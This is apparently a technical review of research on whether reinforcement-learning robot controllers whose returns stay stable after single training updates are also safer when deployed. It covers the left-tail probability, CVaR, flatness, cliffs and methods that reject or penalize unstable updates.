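# Stability Under Parameter Updates and Safety in Deployment: What Is Known About the Link for Learned Policies

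## The claim and the terms it depends on

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes its settings so that later actions earn more. When the actions are continuous quantities, such as the torque of a motor, the problem is called continuous control, and the usual test cases are simulated robots that have to walk, hop or run. A controller trained this way may walk well but fall over after one more training step, even though that step barely changes its settings. Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, measured this weakness in hundreds of controllers and suggested that those without it may also be safer in use, but they did not test that suggestion.

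### A walking robot as the example

The Farama Foundation's *Walker2D* is a standard simulated task in which a controller moves a flat, two-legged robot to the right. The robot has seven body parts joined by six hinges. At each step the controller receives the robot's *state*, which is 17 numbers (eight positions and angles, nine velocities), and returns an *action*, which is six torques between −1 and 1, one per hinge. The simulator then advances by 0.008 seconds and computes a reward, which is one point for staying upright, plus the forward speed, minus a small penalty for large torques. An episode ends early if the torso sinks below a height of 0.8 or tilts by more than one radian. Otherwise it lasts 1,000 steps, or eight seconds. The total reward over the episode is the *return*. A return of 3,000 therefore means roughly that the robot stayed up for the full eight seconds at two metres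 per second.

The *policy* is the function that turns states into actions. Here it is a neural network, and its *parameters*, written θ, are the network's weights. A network of the size that Rahn and colleagues used, with 17 inputs, two hidden layers of 256 units and six outputs, has about 72,000 parameters.

Training changes these parameters in small steps. An algorithm that stores its experience draws a random sample of past transitions (256 in the runs of Rahn and colleagues, from a buffer of up to a million), finds the direction that most quickly increases the estimated return on that sample, and moves the parameters slightly in that direction. This is a *minibatch update*. A different sample would have given a slightly different direction and so a slightly different policy. A training run consists of hundreds of thousands of such updates.

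Three algorithms recur in this literature:

- PPO (proximal policy optimization), from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, collects fresh data with the current policy, passes over it several times, and clips the objective to remove the incentive for large changes in the probability of an action.
- SAC (soft actor-critic), from Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, reuses stored experience and maximizes the randomness of the actions along with the reward.
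- TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient), from Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, also reuses stored experience, trains a policy without randomness, relies on the lower of two value estimates, and updates the policy less often than those estimates.

### What Rahn and colleagues claimed

Rahn and colleagues make the claim in section 3.1 of their paper, after reporting that policies with the same average return can differ widely in how much that return varies after an update. They argue that a practitioner will probably prefer the less variable policy at any given level of return. They explain, "Intuitively, such a policy may correspond to a safer behavior". It would be able to accommodate further updates from its training algorithm more robustly and "possibly to deal with other unexpected sources of perturbation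 during deployment".

"Intuitively" and "may" qualify the whole sentence, while "possibly" qualifies only deployment. The extra hedge on deployment fits the paper's evidence, because every measured return comes from the unmodified simulator. The introduction makes about as strong a claim as section 3.1, calling the same phenomenon a potential driver of instability when a policy moves from simulation to a real robot. *Moments Matter* (Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer, 2026) repeats the worry about real-world transfer, but it too measures only updates and ordinary simulated returns.

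The sentence contains two claims that need separate evidence. Claim A is that a policy with little variation after an update tolerates further training. Claim B is that the same policy tolerates deployment perturbations, which are changes that occur after training, such as a slippery floor or a noisy sensor.

Claim A is close to a restatement of the measurement, but the measurement concerns one update and further training involves many. Each update produces a new policy with its own neighborhood, which may be better or worse than the last. Small risks also add up. If every update carried an independent 5% chance of a collapse, a collapse within the next 14 updates would be more likely than not. The result is also specific to one algorithm, step size and store of data. Claim B is a different kind of claim because a deployed controller usually receives no updates.

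### Three spreads of returns

Authors use "robust" to mean low variation of at least three kinds. We can write the return as $R(\theta, \omega, s)$, where $\theta$ is the policy's parameters, $\omega$ is everything about the environment that stays fixed during an episode (masses, friction, sensor quality), and $s$ is the starting state and any other randomness within the episode.

The *episode spread* is the variation in returns when the policy runs many times with θ and ω fixed. In *Walker2D*, each episode starts with small random offsets in position and velocity, so returns differ a little even for a deterministic policy. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) lists this spread separately from variation over time within a training run and variation between training runs. Much of risk-averse reinforcement learning is about the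 episode spread. For example, *Improving Robustness via Risk Averse Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2020) starts from the observation that even an optimal policy sometimes does badly when the problem is random.

The *update spread* is the variation that appears when ω and $s$ stay fixed and one policy receives many alternative single updates. Rahn and colleagues isolated it by removing every other source of chance. Their simulator is deterministic, their policies are deterministic when tested, and each test starts from the same reference state. Jabs and colleagues make the same distinction between variation from the environment and variation from the draw of minibatches. The update spread also differs from the variation over time that Chan and colleagues measure, because it covers all the updates that could have happened next, while a training curve follows only the sequence that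 happened.

The *environment spread* appears when the parameters stay fixed and ω changes: a heavier torso, a worn joint, a wet floor.

Claim B infers a small environment spread from a small update spread. This does not follow from the definitions, because a function of two variables can change little with one and sharply with the other. A walking policy could keep its return under every update its algorithm might plausibly make and still fall on ice, because all the updated versions rely on the same grip. Another policy could walk with a wide margin of safety at its current weights but lose that ability after the next gradient step.

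A possible common mechanism favors the inference. An update slightly alters the torques in many states, and a push or an extra kilogram alters what the torques achieve. A gait that is always close to falling might fail under either. Rahn and colleagues had seen something similar in one of their illustrated policies with a heavy lower tail, which ran with a curved, sometimes faster and visibly unstable gait. That is a reason to run the experiment, but it doesn't apply to perturbations that affect something other than the gait, such as a camera.

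Claim B also has stronger and weaker versions. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) distinguishes two hypotheses for a parallel question about ordinary neural networks. Under the strong hypothesis, sharpness and generalization correlate closely, perhaps because one causes the other. Under the weak one, the least sharp networks generalize well, but sharper ones may too. The weak version of Claim B would be enough for an engineer choosing a policy to deploy, but only a causal version would justify training for update stability in order to get safety.

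### Measuring the update spread

Let $u(\theta, X)$ be the parameters after one update, where $X$ is the random draw that the update uses, and let $R(\theta)$ be the return with the environment and the start held fixed. Rahn and colleagues call the mapping from θ to $R(\theta)$ the *return landscape*, and define the *post-update return* as

$$\mathcal{R}(\theta) = R(u(\theta, X)), \qquad X \sim P,$$

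where $P$ depends on the training algorithm. The distribution of this random quantity is the *post-update return distribution*. To estimate it, they went back to the same θ 1,000 times, applied a different single update each time, and ran each resulting policy for 1,000 steps. The updates do not accumulate. A policy has *update stability* when this distribution is narrow with a thin lower tail, and it lies in a *noisy neighborhood* when single updates lead to widely different returns.

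For the lower tail Rahn and colleagues introduced the *left-tail probability*, or LTP:

$$\mathrm{LTP}_\alpha(Y) = P\left[\,0 \le Y < \alpha \cdot \mathrm{mode}(Y)\,\right].$$

They set α to ½, so the LTP is the share of updates after which the return falls below half of its most common value. They take that value from the fullest bin of a 100-bin histogram. The mode has an advantage over the mean here because a batch of failures lowers the mean, perhaps to a value that no single run produces. The formula assumes positive returns.

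*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, comes from finance and is the average of the worst fraction of outcomes. For $n$ returns sorted from lowest to highest, and $k = \alpha n$ a whole number,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} y_{(i)}.$$

At α = 0.1 this is the mean of the worst 10%, and at α = 1 it is the ordinary mean. Conventions vary: in *Improving Robustness via Risk Averse Distributional Reinforcement Learning* it is α = 0 that gives the ordinary mean. CVaR can equally well describe the episode spread or the environment spread, so a CVaR figure means little until one knows what varied. (It also has an equivalent form as a worst case over reweighted outcomes, which is where its formal link to robustness comes from.)

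Suppose that 1,000 different updates to a walking policy lead to 950 returns of 3,000 and 50 returns of 500. The failures are robots that walk normally for a little over a second and then fall. The mean is (950 × 3,000 + 50 × 500) / 1,000 = 2,875. The standard deviation is 2,500 × √(0.95 × 0.05), about 545. The mode is 3,000, half of it is 1,500, and 50 updates in 1,000 fall below that, so the LTP is 5%. The worst 10% are 100 returns, 50 of them at 500 and 50 at 3,000, which makes the CVaR 1,750. Three invented policies for comparison show what each number misses:

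| Returns after 1,000 updates | Mean | Standard deviation | LTP | 10% CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950 at 3,000, 50 at 500 | 2,875 | 545 | 5% | 1,750 |
| all at 2,875 | 2,875 | 0 | 0% | 2,875 |
| 950 at 3,000, 50 at 1,600 | 2,930 | 305 | 0% | 2,300 |
| all at 400 | 400 | 0 | 0% | 400 |

The mean is the same in the top two rows. The LTP does not reflect the drop of almost half in the third row, and in the last row it gives a perfect score to a robot that can hardly walk. Rahn and colleagues knew about this last problem, so they used CVaR in their rule for accepting or rejecting updates.

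The 50 failures behind the 5% came from 50 other sets of weights, which this robot will never run. If its owner freezes the weights and nothing in the environment changes, the robot will walk exactly as it did before, every time, so the 5% is not its chance of falling in deployment.

### Flatness

Many studies that bear on claim B measure *flatness* instead, which is small loss of return when the parameters move a fixed distance. It comes in an average and a worst-case form:

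$$R(\theta) - \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\left[R(\theta+\delta)\right] \qquad \text{and} \qquad R(\theta) - \min_{\|\delta\| \le \rho} R(\theta+\delta),$$

where δ is random noise of scale ρ in the average form and any shift of length up to ρ in the worst-case form. These are the usual definitions of sharpness, as in *Early Period of Training Impacts Adaptation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024), with return in place of training loss and the sign turned round. Small values mean a flat landscape. Lee and Yoon (2025), in *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*, use a stricter definition for their theory, under which the expected return must stay exactly the same for every shift up to a given length.

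Flatness and update stability are related, but a policy can have one without the other. Training updates move the weights in directions computed from minibatches of experience. A random direction among 72,000 dimensions is almost at right angles to any of these, and the worst direction may be one that no minibatch would ever produce. So a policy that tolerates random noise in its weights may still collapse after a real update. Rahn and colleagues used random noise with a standard deviation of 0.0003 as a convenient stand-in for updates in some of their experiments, but flatness and update stability are still different quantities.

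### What can change in deployment

Robustness tests compare a policy's return in the *nominal environment*, the unperturbed one in which it trained, with its return after some change. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025) offers disturbances of several types and frequencies across more than 60 basic tasks, and *RobustRLlib* (2026) has a toolbox of disturbances ranging from sensor noise to pushes. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) gives a compact protocol with exact settings. *BERRY* (2023), on drones whose chips run at low voltage to save energy, and *Analyzing and Improving Fault Tolerance of Learning-Based Navigation Systems* (2021) cover damage to the controller's own hardware.

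| Perturbation | Examples | Acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty observations | random noise, a constant sensor offset, late readings (*RobustRLlib*) | the world |
| Disturbed actions | noise of 0.05 or 0.10, a delay of one or two steps, a 10% chance that an action component drops out, all actions scaled by 0.85 (*Beyond Conservatism*) | the world |
| Changed physics | torso mass from 0.5 to 1.5 times normal, friction from 0.4 to 1.6 times normal (Lee and Yoon) | the world |
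| External forces | pushes on the body (*RobustRLlib*) | the world |
| Changed surroundings | a moved object or goal (*RobustRLlib*) | the world |
| Memory errors | flipped bits in stored weights and in intermediate results (*BERRY*) | the weights, and the network's running computation |
| Other hardware faults | permanent or passing faults in the chip that holds the policy (*Analyzing and Improving Fault Tolerance of Learning-Based Navigation Systems*) | the weights, among other things |

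"The world" here means everything outside the network, including the sensors and motors. A changed reward does not belong under claim B, because a policy that has stopped learning does not use the reward, though some surveys of robust reinforcement learning include it in such lists.

For the rows marked "the world", θ does not change, so update stability can help only through some link between the parameters and the behavior they produce. Damaged weights are the closest deployment equivalent of a training update because both change θ, but the resemblance is loose. One update at the learning rate that Rahn and colleagues used for TD3 and SAC moves each weight by roughly 0.0003 at most, in a direction meant to raise the return. A flipped bit changes a single weight, possibly by a great deal, and the direction of the change is not chosen to raise the return.

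## How much the return changes after a single update

Rahn and colleagues first measured policies as standard algorithms had produced them, and only later tried to make them more stable.

### The measurements

Rahn and colleagues trained TD3, SAC and PPO 20 times each with different random seeds, and saved ten policies at equal intervals during every run. This gave 200 policies per algorithm and 600 in total. Training lasted one million simulated steps for TD3 and SAC and 60 million for PPO, which needs more data to reach a comparable return. They estimated the post-update return distribution of each saved policy from 1,000 updates. The main tasks used four robots from Brax, a simulator that can run many copies of a robot in parallel: the two-legged walker2d, a one-legged hopper, a four-legged ant, and the halfcheetah, a flat running animal with one front leg and one back leg. The total of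 600 policies is probably per robot, because 600 policies with 1,000 updates each would give 600,000 runs, and the researchers mention millions.

PPO keeps no store of past experience, so each of its updates used a new batch of data collected by a randomly perturbed version of the policy. The learning rate, which controls the size of a step, was also higher for PPO (0.0026) than for the other two algorithms (0.0003). The results are therefore a poor basis for ranking the algorithms, since a PPO policy might look less stable only because its updates were larger. Comparisons between policies from the same algorithm don't have this problem.

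On every robot, policies with about the same mean return after an update differed widely in standard deviation and LTP. They also differed in skewness, a measure of lopsidedness that is negative when a distribution's long tail is on the low side. Many policies, including some from each of the three algorithms, collapsed after some of the updates, with LTPs of up to roughly 10%. With 1,000 updates, the sampling error on an LTP of 10% is about one percentage point, so chance cannot explain the gap between these policies and those that never collapsed.

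### How an updated policy fails

A low return after an update could mean that the robot walks worse all the time, or that it walks as before and then falls. To find out which, Rahn and colleagues randomly picked ten TD3 policies with an LTP above zero for each robot. They updated each policy many times and selected one successful run, with a return within 10% of the mean, and one failing run, with a return below half of the mode.

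They then compared the two runs by plotting a point for each time *t*, with the successful run's total reward so far on the horizontal axis and the failing run's on the vertical axis. While both robots earn reward at the same rate, the points follow the diagonal. If the failing robot earned reward half as fast throughout, the points would follow a line with half that slope. When the failing robot falls, its total stops growing and the line turns horizontal. For example, if both robots earn three points per step and one falls at step 400, the line runs diagonally to (1,200, 1,200) and then horizontally to (3,000, 1,200).

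Nearly all the pairs started on the diagonal, and many then turned abruptly horizontal. For walker2d, the turn marks a fall that ends the episode. Halfcheetah episodes do not end early, so a failing halfcheetah instead got stuck in a position that earned little reward. Sometimes it recovered and again earned as much per step as its successful counterpart. The results for the hopper and the ant were broadly similar. In still images from one walker2d pair, the two gaits look alike until just before the fall.

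So the robot can still walk after the update, but its torques change slightly, and at some moment that change is enough to throw it out of its gait. Rahn and colleagues conclude that some policies "exist on the edge of failure". How such a small difference can grow into a fall depends on the robot's dynamics, which a later section covers. Because they chose only policies known to collapse, and one pair of runs for each, their analysis describes what a collapse looks like but not how common it is.

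### Unstable gaits

If a policy is on the edge of failure, its gait might show it. The main example is a pair of SAC policies for the hopper with similar returns. One holds its body upright and is sometimes slower, but is very stable. The other bends into a curve and is sometimes faster, but it trips more easily, and its post-update return distribution has a thick lower tail. Rahn and colleagues also put videos of pairs like this online:

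| Robot and algorithm | Steadier policy: mean return (standard deviation) | More variable policy: mean return (standard deviation) | Difference in gait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfcheetah, TD3 | 5,152 (442) | 5,142 (2,042) | stays close to the ground, or often tips up and finally falls on its back |
| Hopper, SAC | 1,713 (117) | 1,721 (820) | upright, or curved and prone to tripping |
| Ant, SAC | 2,548 (536) | 2,609 (1,659) | the more variable ant runs too fast to guard against flipping over |
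| Walker2d, TD3 | 2,241 (94) | 2,229 (922) | fairly upright, or leaning back to take wider steps |

The means in each pair differ by less than 3%, while the standard deviations differ by a factor of three to ten.

This is the paper's best evidence for the shared mechanism behind claim B, a gait so close to falling that either a slightly wrong torque or an uneven floor could cause a fall. If the LTP measures how close a gait is to falling, it should predict falls from both causes.

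The evidence is thin, though, because Rahn and colleagues chose the pairs to illustrate the difference and described the gaits from watching them. They did not compare a measure of the gait, such as how far the torso leans, with the LTP across all 600 policies. An LTP could be high for reasons unrelated to a visibly risky gait.

Matching the policies by their mean return after an update also makes a link between collapses and speed more likely to appear. If one policy returns 1,700 after every update and another drops to 200 after a tenth of its updates, the second has to return about 1,870 after the rest to reach the same mean. Among policies with equal means, the ones that collapse must earn more when they don't collapse, and on these robots much of the reward is for speed. This explains some of the contrast between fast, risky gaits and slow, safe ones. A comparison meant to predict safety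 in deployment would match policies by the return they earn without any update.

### Other starting states, simulators and games

All of these returns were measured from the same reference state, so the collapses could have been specific to that state. To check, Rahn and colleagues took three TD3 runs each for the ant and walker2d and started the robots from many states encountered during training. The lower tails remained, and they did not clearly depend on whether a state came from early or late in training.

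They repeated the measurements for TD3 and SAC on five tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a separate collection of simulated robots. Two tasks use a four-legged robot, and three use a humanoid that has to stand, walk or run. Policies with similar mean returns again differed in spread. For the running humanoid, mean returns stayed below 200 out of a possible 1,000, too low for the LTP to be informative.

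They also tested discrete actions on four Atari games (Qbert, Ms. Pac-Man, Breakout and Seaquest). They trained PPO five times on each game for ten million steps and again applied 1,000 updates to each of ten policies per run. In most cases the returns varied a lot relative to their mean, so sensitivity to single updates is not limited to walking robots. But the distributions varied in shape, and the LTP often described them poorly. This is probably because an arcade score can stop at many levels, depending on when the player loses a life, while a robot's return tends to have one usual value.

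Rahn and colleagues also examined whether the roughness depends on step size. They enlarged the plot of the hopper's noisy neighborhood twice, and the finer versions looked much like the original. If that held in general, smaller updates would still lead to sudden drops in return. However, one neighborhood is weak evidence for this, and the cloning experiments of Block and colleagues, described below, suggest the opposite, because sharply reducing the learning rate made the reward steadier.

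### Behavior or weights

A network's weights determine its behavior, but different weights can produce nearly the same behavior. Claim B is more plausible if update stability comes from the behavior, because a push or a slippery floor acts on the robot's gait, whichever weights produce it. If update stability comes mainly from how the weights are arranged, it matters much less once training stops and the weights no longer change.

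Rahn and colleagues ran an experiment that bears on this, although they designed it to answer a different question. In *behavior cloning*, a new network learns to copy the actions of an existing policy, its teacher. They wanted to know whether the return of a policy trained this way varies less after a single update than that of a policy trained by reinforcement learning. For each of the four Brax robots, they took five policies from each of ten TD3 runs as teachers. For each teacher, they collected the states that the TD3 run had stored up to that point, labeled each state with the action the teacher would take, and trained a new network on these pairs for one million gradient steps. They saved ten policies during training and measured each with 1,000 single updates, this time using the cloning objective.

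On average, the clones had about the same LTP as their teachers. A TD3 update relies on a learned estimate of future reward, which can be wrong, while a cloning update moves the network toward actions known to be right for the clone. Since the clones collapsed too, errors in the reward estimate are not necessary for a collapse.

Whether a particular clone inherited the LTP of its own teacher depended on the robot:

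| Robot | Correlation of mean returns | Correlation of LTPs | Share of variance in LTP that a straight line accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfcheetah | 0.995 | 0.976 | 95% |
| Ant | 0.994 | 0.763 | 58% |
| Hopper | 0.753 | 0.449 | 20% |
| Walker2d | 0.973 | 0.218 | 5% |

(The last column is the square of the one before it.)

The cloning results suggest that update stability depends on both the gait and the particular weights, in proportions that vary with the robot. A clone imitates its teacher's gait but does not inherit its weights. On the halfcheetah, the clones' LTPs correlated almost perfectly with their teachers', whereas the correlation should have been near zero if only the weights mattered. The walker2d clones matched their teachers' mean returns almost perfectly, yet their LTPs were close to unrelated, so the gait alone does not seem to determine LTP. LTP also carried over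 poorly on the hopper, which is awkward for claim B because the hopper is the main example of a risky gait.

The experiment does not cleanly separate the effects of behavior from those of weights, because the teachers received TD3 updates and the clones received cloning updates, which move the weights in different directions. A clone also copies its teacher only approximately, and when the robot is close to falling, a small difference in action may determine whether it falls. On the hopper, even the mean returns of clones and teachers correlated at only 0.75, so many of those clones probably did not move quite like their teachers.

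Measurement error lowers the correlations too. If a policy has a true LTP of 1%, about ten of 1,000 updates will make it collapse, give or take three. If most of the walker2d policies had small and similar LTPs, this noise would hide part of any real relationship. Differences in return could raise the correlations. The teachers came from five stages of training, and if LTP tends to change with return, teachers and clones would have correlated LTPs because their returns match. A correlation among policies of equal return would remove this effect, but Rahn and colleagues did not report one.

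Independent experiments on cloning support the idea that the network contributes to changes in return. In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) used 1,000 recorded episodes to clone a walker2d policy trained with SAC. The error in copying the expert's actions fell smoothly, but the reward jumped up and down, even from one gradient step to the next. The jumps continued even with unlimited new data.

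The size of the jumps depended on the network. On a scale where the best clones score about 1.00, the reward of a four-layer network with 256 units per layer varied over a range of 0.13 during the middle half of training. For a six-layer transformer, which also received earlier states and actions, the range was 0.65. Both networks finished at 1.00. When Block and colleagues tested running averages of the weights instead of the latest weights, the ranges fell to 0.03 and 0.10.

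Clones of the same kind of expert can therefore have the same final reward but differ greatly in stability. However, these ranges measure variation over time within a run, not the update spread. Clones with equal rewards may also have different gaits, particularly when only one of the networks has access to past inputs.

Rahn and colleagues used networks with ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and output zero for negative ones. Multiplying such a unit's bias and all its incoming weights by 100, and dividing its outgoing weights by 100, leaves the network's torques exactly the same in every state, because the unit's output is 100 times larger but counts for a hundredth as much. But a shift of 0.0003 in one of the outgoing weights now changes the torque by 100 times as much as before. The original and rescaled networks would therefore behave identically on ice, with a heavy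 torso or with a noisy sensor, but could respond very differently to the next update.

Update stability therefore always depends on more than a policy's behavior. Without further assumptions, no theorem can show that a policy that is stable under updates will also tolerate changes in its environment. But training may rarely produce such lopsided weights, and if so, LTP could still be a useful predictor in practice.

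### Cliffs and the width of neighborhoods

Sullivan, Terry and colleagues (2022) had already reported sudden drops in return near trained policies in *Cliff Diving*. They plotted average returns around policies trained with PPO on 27 common tasks, including ten simulated physical systems and twelve Atari games. When they moved the weights in random directions, they scaled the changes to the size of the existing weights, which guards against the rescaling problem just described.

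Sullivan and colleagues also moved the weights along the *policy gradient*, the direction that training is meant to follow, which they estimated from a million simulated steps. Returns often changed much faster in this direction than in a random one, and in some places they rose briefly and then dropped sharply. The researchers called these drops *cliffs* and found them occasionally in almost every task.

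In their next experiment, they counted a drop in return as a cliff if it was at least 50% and occurred within a distance of 0.04 along the gradient, scaled to length one. The drop also had to cover at least a quarter of the task's full range of returns, to exclude evaluation noise. They selected 12 policies next to cliffs and 12 others, and trained each for a few steps to compare PPO with A2C, an older policy-gradient method without PPO's clipping. They tried eight combinations of learning rate and amount of data per update. A2C lost between 0.3% and 8.5% of its return on average when it started near a cliff. When it started elsewhere, its return rose in seven of the eight combinations, by up to 4.4%.

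PPO's return changed by no more than 0.4% in either group. Sullivan and colleagues took this as evidence that PPO avoids cliffs. But PPO also made almost no progress from the ordinary policies, so it may have changed the policy very little. They acknowledged that they had not identified which part of PPO was responsible, and that some of their settings were deliberately poor. Rahn and colleagues later found heavy lower tails among PPO policies as well, so any protection PPO has is incomplete.

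A cliff also differs from the LTP because it describes the average return along one carefully estimated direction, whereas the LTP describes many ordinary updates, each based on limited data. A cliff is closer to a measure of flatness in the direction where flatness probably matters most for training.

The return changed less sharply along random directions in those plots, which suggests that noise in the weights may be a poor substitute for real updates, but a later comparison gives more mixed evidence. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution*, Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues (2026) compared PPO and several of its variants with evolution strategies, a method that tries many random changes to the weights and moves toward those that earned higher returns. They measured how far they could move the weights in random directions, relative to the size of the weights, before half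 of the altered policies no longer solved the task. In 13 small control and navigation settings, the typical distance for evolution strategies was 3.9 times that for PPO.

Measuring in random directions could have misrepresented PPO, whose updates are not random, so Nisioti and colleagues repeated the measurement along PPO's actual updates. The neighborhood was just as narrow as in random directions. For ReDo-PPO, a variant that resets inactive units, the neighborhood was about twice as wide along its own updates as in random directions. How well random noise approximates real updates can therefore depend on the algorithm.

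### The missing test

Rahn, Sullivan, Block and their colleagues ran their policies only in the nominal environment, so none of these results is direct evidence for claim B. Nisioti and colleagues came closer to testing it. They switched the task repeatedly during training, for example by tripling the length of the pole that a cart has to balance, adding a constant offset to the observations, or reversing the order of the actions. At each switch, they recorded the return in the new task before any training on it. Evolution strategies, which had the widest neighborhoods, had the highest return then in 10 of 14 settings, and in 8 of those 10 the advantage over every reinforcement learning method was statistically significant.

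That fits claim B, but it compares whole training methods, which differ in much more than the width of their neighborhoods. The policies had also been through earlier switches, and in some settings two tasks alternated, so the policies had already trained on the "new" task. The measure of width was flatness under random changes, not the spread after single updates.

The checks that engineers already make before deployment do not show whether a policy's LTP is related to its performance on hardware. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Change of Frame Makes the Capture Point Proprioceptive*, trained a humanoid robot to balance on one leg. They chose which saved policy to deploy by comparing candidates from a single training run on 90 validation motions. The chosen policy balanced cleanly on 89 of 90 further motions in simulation and also ran on the real robot. This kind of selection compares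 policies without updating them, so a policy from a noisy neighborhood could be chosen as easily as one from a quiet neighborhood. Without an LTP for each candidate, we cannot compare LTP with performance on the hardware.

Policies like those of Rahn and colleagues would be enough to test Claim B directly. Running 600 policies in 100 altered versions of the simulator, with different masses, friction and sensor noise, would take 60,000 runs, a tenth of the number needed to test 1,000 updates per policy. If Claim B is right, policies with a higher LTP would lose more of their return in the altered simulators than policies with a lower LTP and the same return in the normal one.

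## Training methods that aim for stability under further updates

Several newer methods are designed to keep returns steady after an update, unlike the algorithms that trained the policies described so far. These methods are relevant to claim A, that update-stable policies tolerate further training. Before building one of them, Rahn and colleagues studied how stable and unstable policies are connected.

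### Paths between stable and unstable policies

They picked pairs of TD3 policies with similar mean returns but different standard deviations or LTPs, and mixed their weights:

$$\theta_\lambda = \lambda\,\theta_1 + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_2, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

At λ = ½, each weight is the average of the corresponding weights in the two policies, and such a mixture is not guaranteed to walk. The return dropped to very little over whole stretches of the path between policies from different training runs. For pairs from the same run, which were 100,000 to 700,000 training steps apart, the return stayed near the level of the two ends, and the path led from a noisy neighborhood to a quiet one.

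In a larger test, Rahn and colleagues sampled 500 pairs of policies from the same run and 500 from different runs for each robot. They evaluated 100 mixtures per pair, adding slight random noise to the weights, and counted a mixture as collapsed if its return was below 10% of the worse policy's return. Mixtures of policies from the same run almost never collapsed. On four Atari games, same-run mixtures again collapsed far less often than mixtures from different runs. Rahn and colleagues suggest that each run specializes in one family of behaviors.

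An engineer could therefore search a single run's saved policies for a more stable one with about the same return. The result also complicates claim A. These pairs came from ordinary training, so a run can move between quiet and noisy neighborhoods while its return hardly changes, and a policy's low LTP may not last as training continues.

### Rejecting updates that lead to noisy neighborhoods

Mixing weights only helps someone who already has a stable policy to move toward. Without one, Rahn and colleagues filtered the updates that TD3 proposed. Their procedure needs a CVaR level α, a number of samples *N* and a tolerance δ, and it repeats four steps:

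1. From the current parameters θ, compute *N* alternative updates, run each resulting policy for one episode, and record the returns.
2. Draw a minibatch and compute one proposed update, which gives θ′.
3. From θ′, compute *N* further alternative updates and record their returns in the same way.
4. Accept θ′ if $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta') \ge (1-\delta)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta)$. Otherwise restore the networks and the stored experience to their state before the proposal.

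The walking policy from the earlier example, which fell after 5% of updates, has a 10% CVaR of 1,750. With a tolerance of 2%, a proposed policy needs a CVaR of at least 1,715. If 6% of updates to the proposed policy led to a fall, its CVaR would be 1,500 and the procedure would reject it. At 4%, its CVaR would be 2,000 and the procedure would accept it. The procedure does not use the return of θ′ itself, so it can reject a proposed policy that walks well if too many updates to that policy lead to a fall.

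The tolerance allows for sampling error, but it also permits a slow decline. If 40 accepted updates each lowered the CVaR by 2%, it would fall by 55% in total.

Rahn and colleagues ranked policies by the worst 10% of their returns (α = 0.1), which gave the best balance between robustness and return in their experiments. Ranking by mean return ignored the left-tail probability (LTP), while ranking by the worst 1% put more weight on it.

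They applied the procedure five times to each of at least ten TD3 policies per robot. After 40 gradient steps, it had reduced the LTP more than ordinary TD3 did from the same starting points. This comparison matters because a policy that starts in an unusually noisy neighborhood is likely to reach a quieter one by chance.

A few dozen updates are often enough to reach a region of parameter space where returns vary less after an update. But Rahn and colleagues selected updates by the lower tail of post-update returns and evaluated the policies on the same tail. They did not test whether the stabilized policies collapsed less often when ordinary training continued without this selection.

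Each proposed update requires 2*N* episodes. If *N* were 1,000, as in their measurements, 40 proposals would take 80,000 episodes, or up to 80 million simulated steps, compared with one million for the original training. Reusing the returns from the previous round would roughly halve the number of episodes. On a physical robot, running these episodes would also cause many of the falls the procedure is meant to prevent.

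### Penalizing the shape of the predicted returns

Jabs and colleagues looked for a cheaper signal in something that PPO already computes. PPO trains a second network, the *critic*, to predict the return from each state. The *advantage* of an action is how much better it turned out than the critic predicted, and PPO makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. Jabs and colleagues replaced the critic's single prediction with 51 quantiles that describe a whole distribution of returns, $Z(s_t)$. They then subtracted a penalty from the advantage:

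$$\hat{A}_t \leftarrow \hat{A}_t - w\,\mathrm{Kurt}(Z(s_t)) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \hat{A}_t \leftarrow \hat{A}_t - w\,\mathrm{Skew}(Z(s_t)).$$

Kurtosis measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are, and *w* sets the strength of the penalty. The method uses a prediction of the episode spread to reduce the update spread.

They trained five versions of PPO on the four Brax robots, with ten random seeds and 60 million steps each. The table gives the standard deviation of the return after a single update:

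| Robot | PPO | PPO with CVaR rejection | Distributional critic alone | With kurtosis penalty | With skewness penalty | Correlation between critic and return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 106 | 89 | 94 | 77 | 98 | 0.49 |
| HalfCheetah | 265 | 370 | 313 | 413 | 288 | 0.74 |
| Hopper | 234 | 207 | 234 | 58 | 142 | 0.50 |
| Walker2D | 799 | 643 | 1,246 | 196 | 227 | 0.20 |

The kurtosis penalty reduced the standard deviation by 75% on Walker2D and Hopper and by 27% on Ant, with similar returns, but increased it by 56% on HalfCheetah. The rejection method was also worse than plain PPO on HalfCheetah, by 40%, and was only 12% to 20% better on the other robots. The distributional critic alone does not explain the improvement, because it made Walker2D much less stable when used without a penalty.

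Jabs and colleagues attribute the pattern to the critic. They sampled 10,000 minibatches per robot and checked how closely the critic's predictions followed the actual returns after an update (last column). The predictions were fairly accurate on HalfCheetah, so PPO was already stable there and had little to gain. This explanation fits the contrast between HalfCheetah and the other robots, but Ant and Hopper gained very different amounts despite having nearly the same correlation. It also doesn't explain why the kurtosis penalty makes HalfCheetah so much worse.

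The printed formulas raise further doubts about the mechanism. The text describes the skewness penalty as applying to asymmetry in either direction, but the formula doesn't take the absolute value of the skewness. A distribution with a long tail of low returns has negative skewness, so subtracting the penalty raises the action's advantage, by 0.2 when *w* = 0.1 and the skewness is −2. As written, the formula favors the left-skewed returns that a safety-minded engineer would want to avoid.

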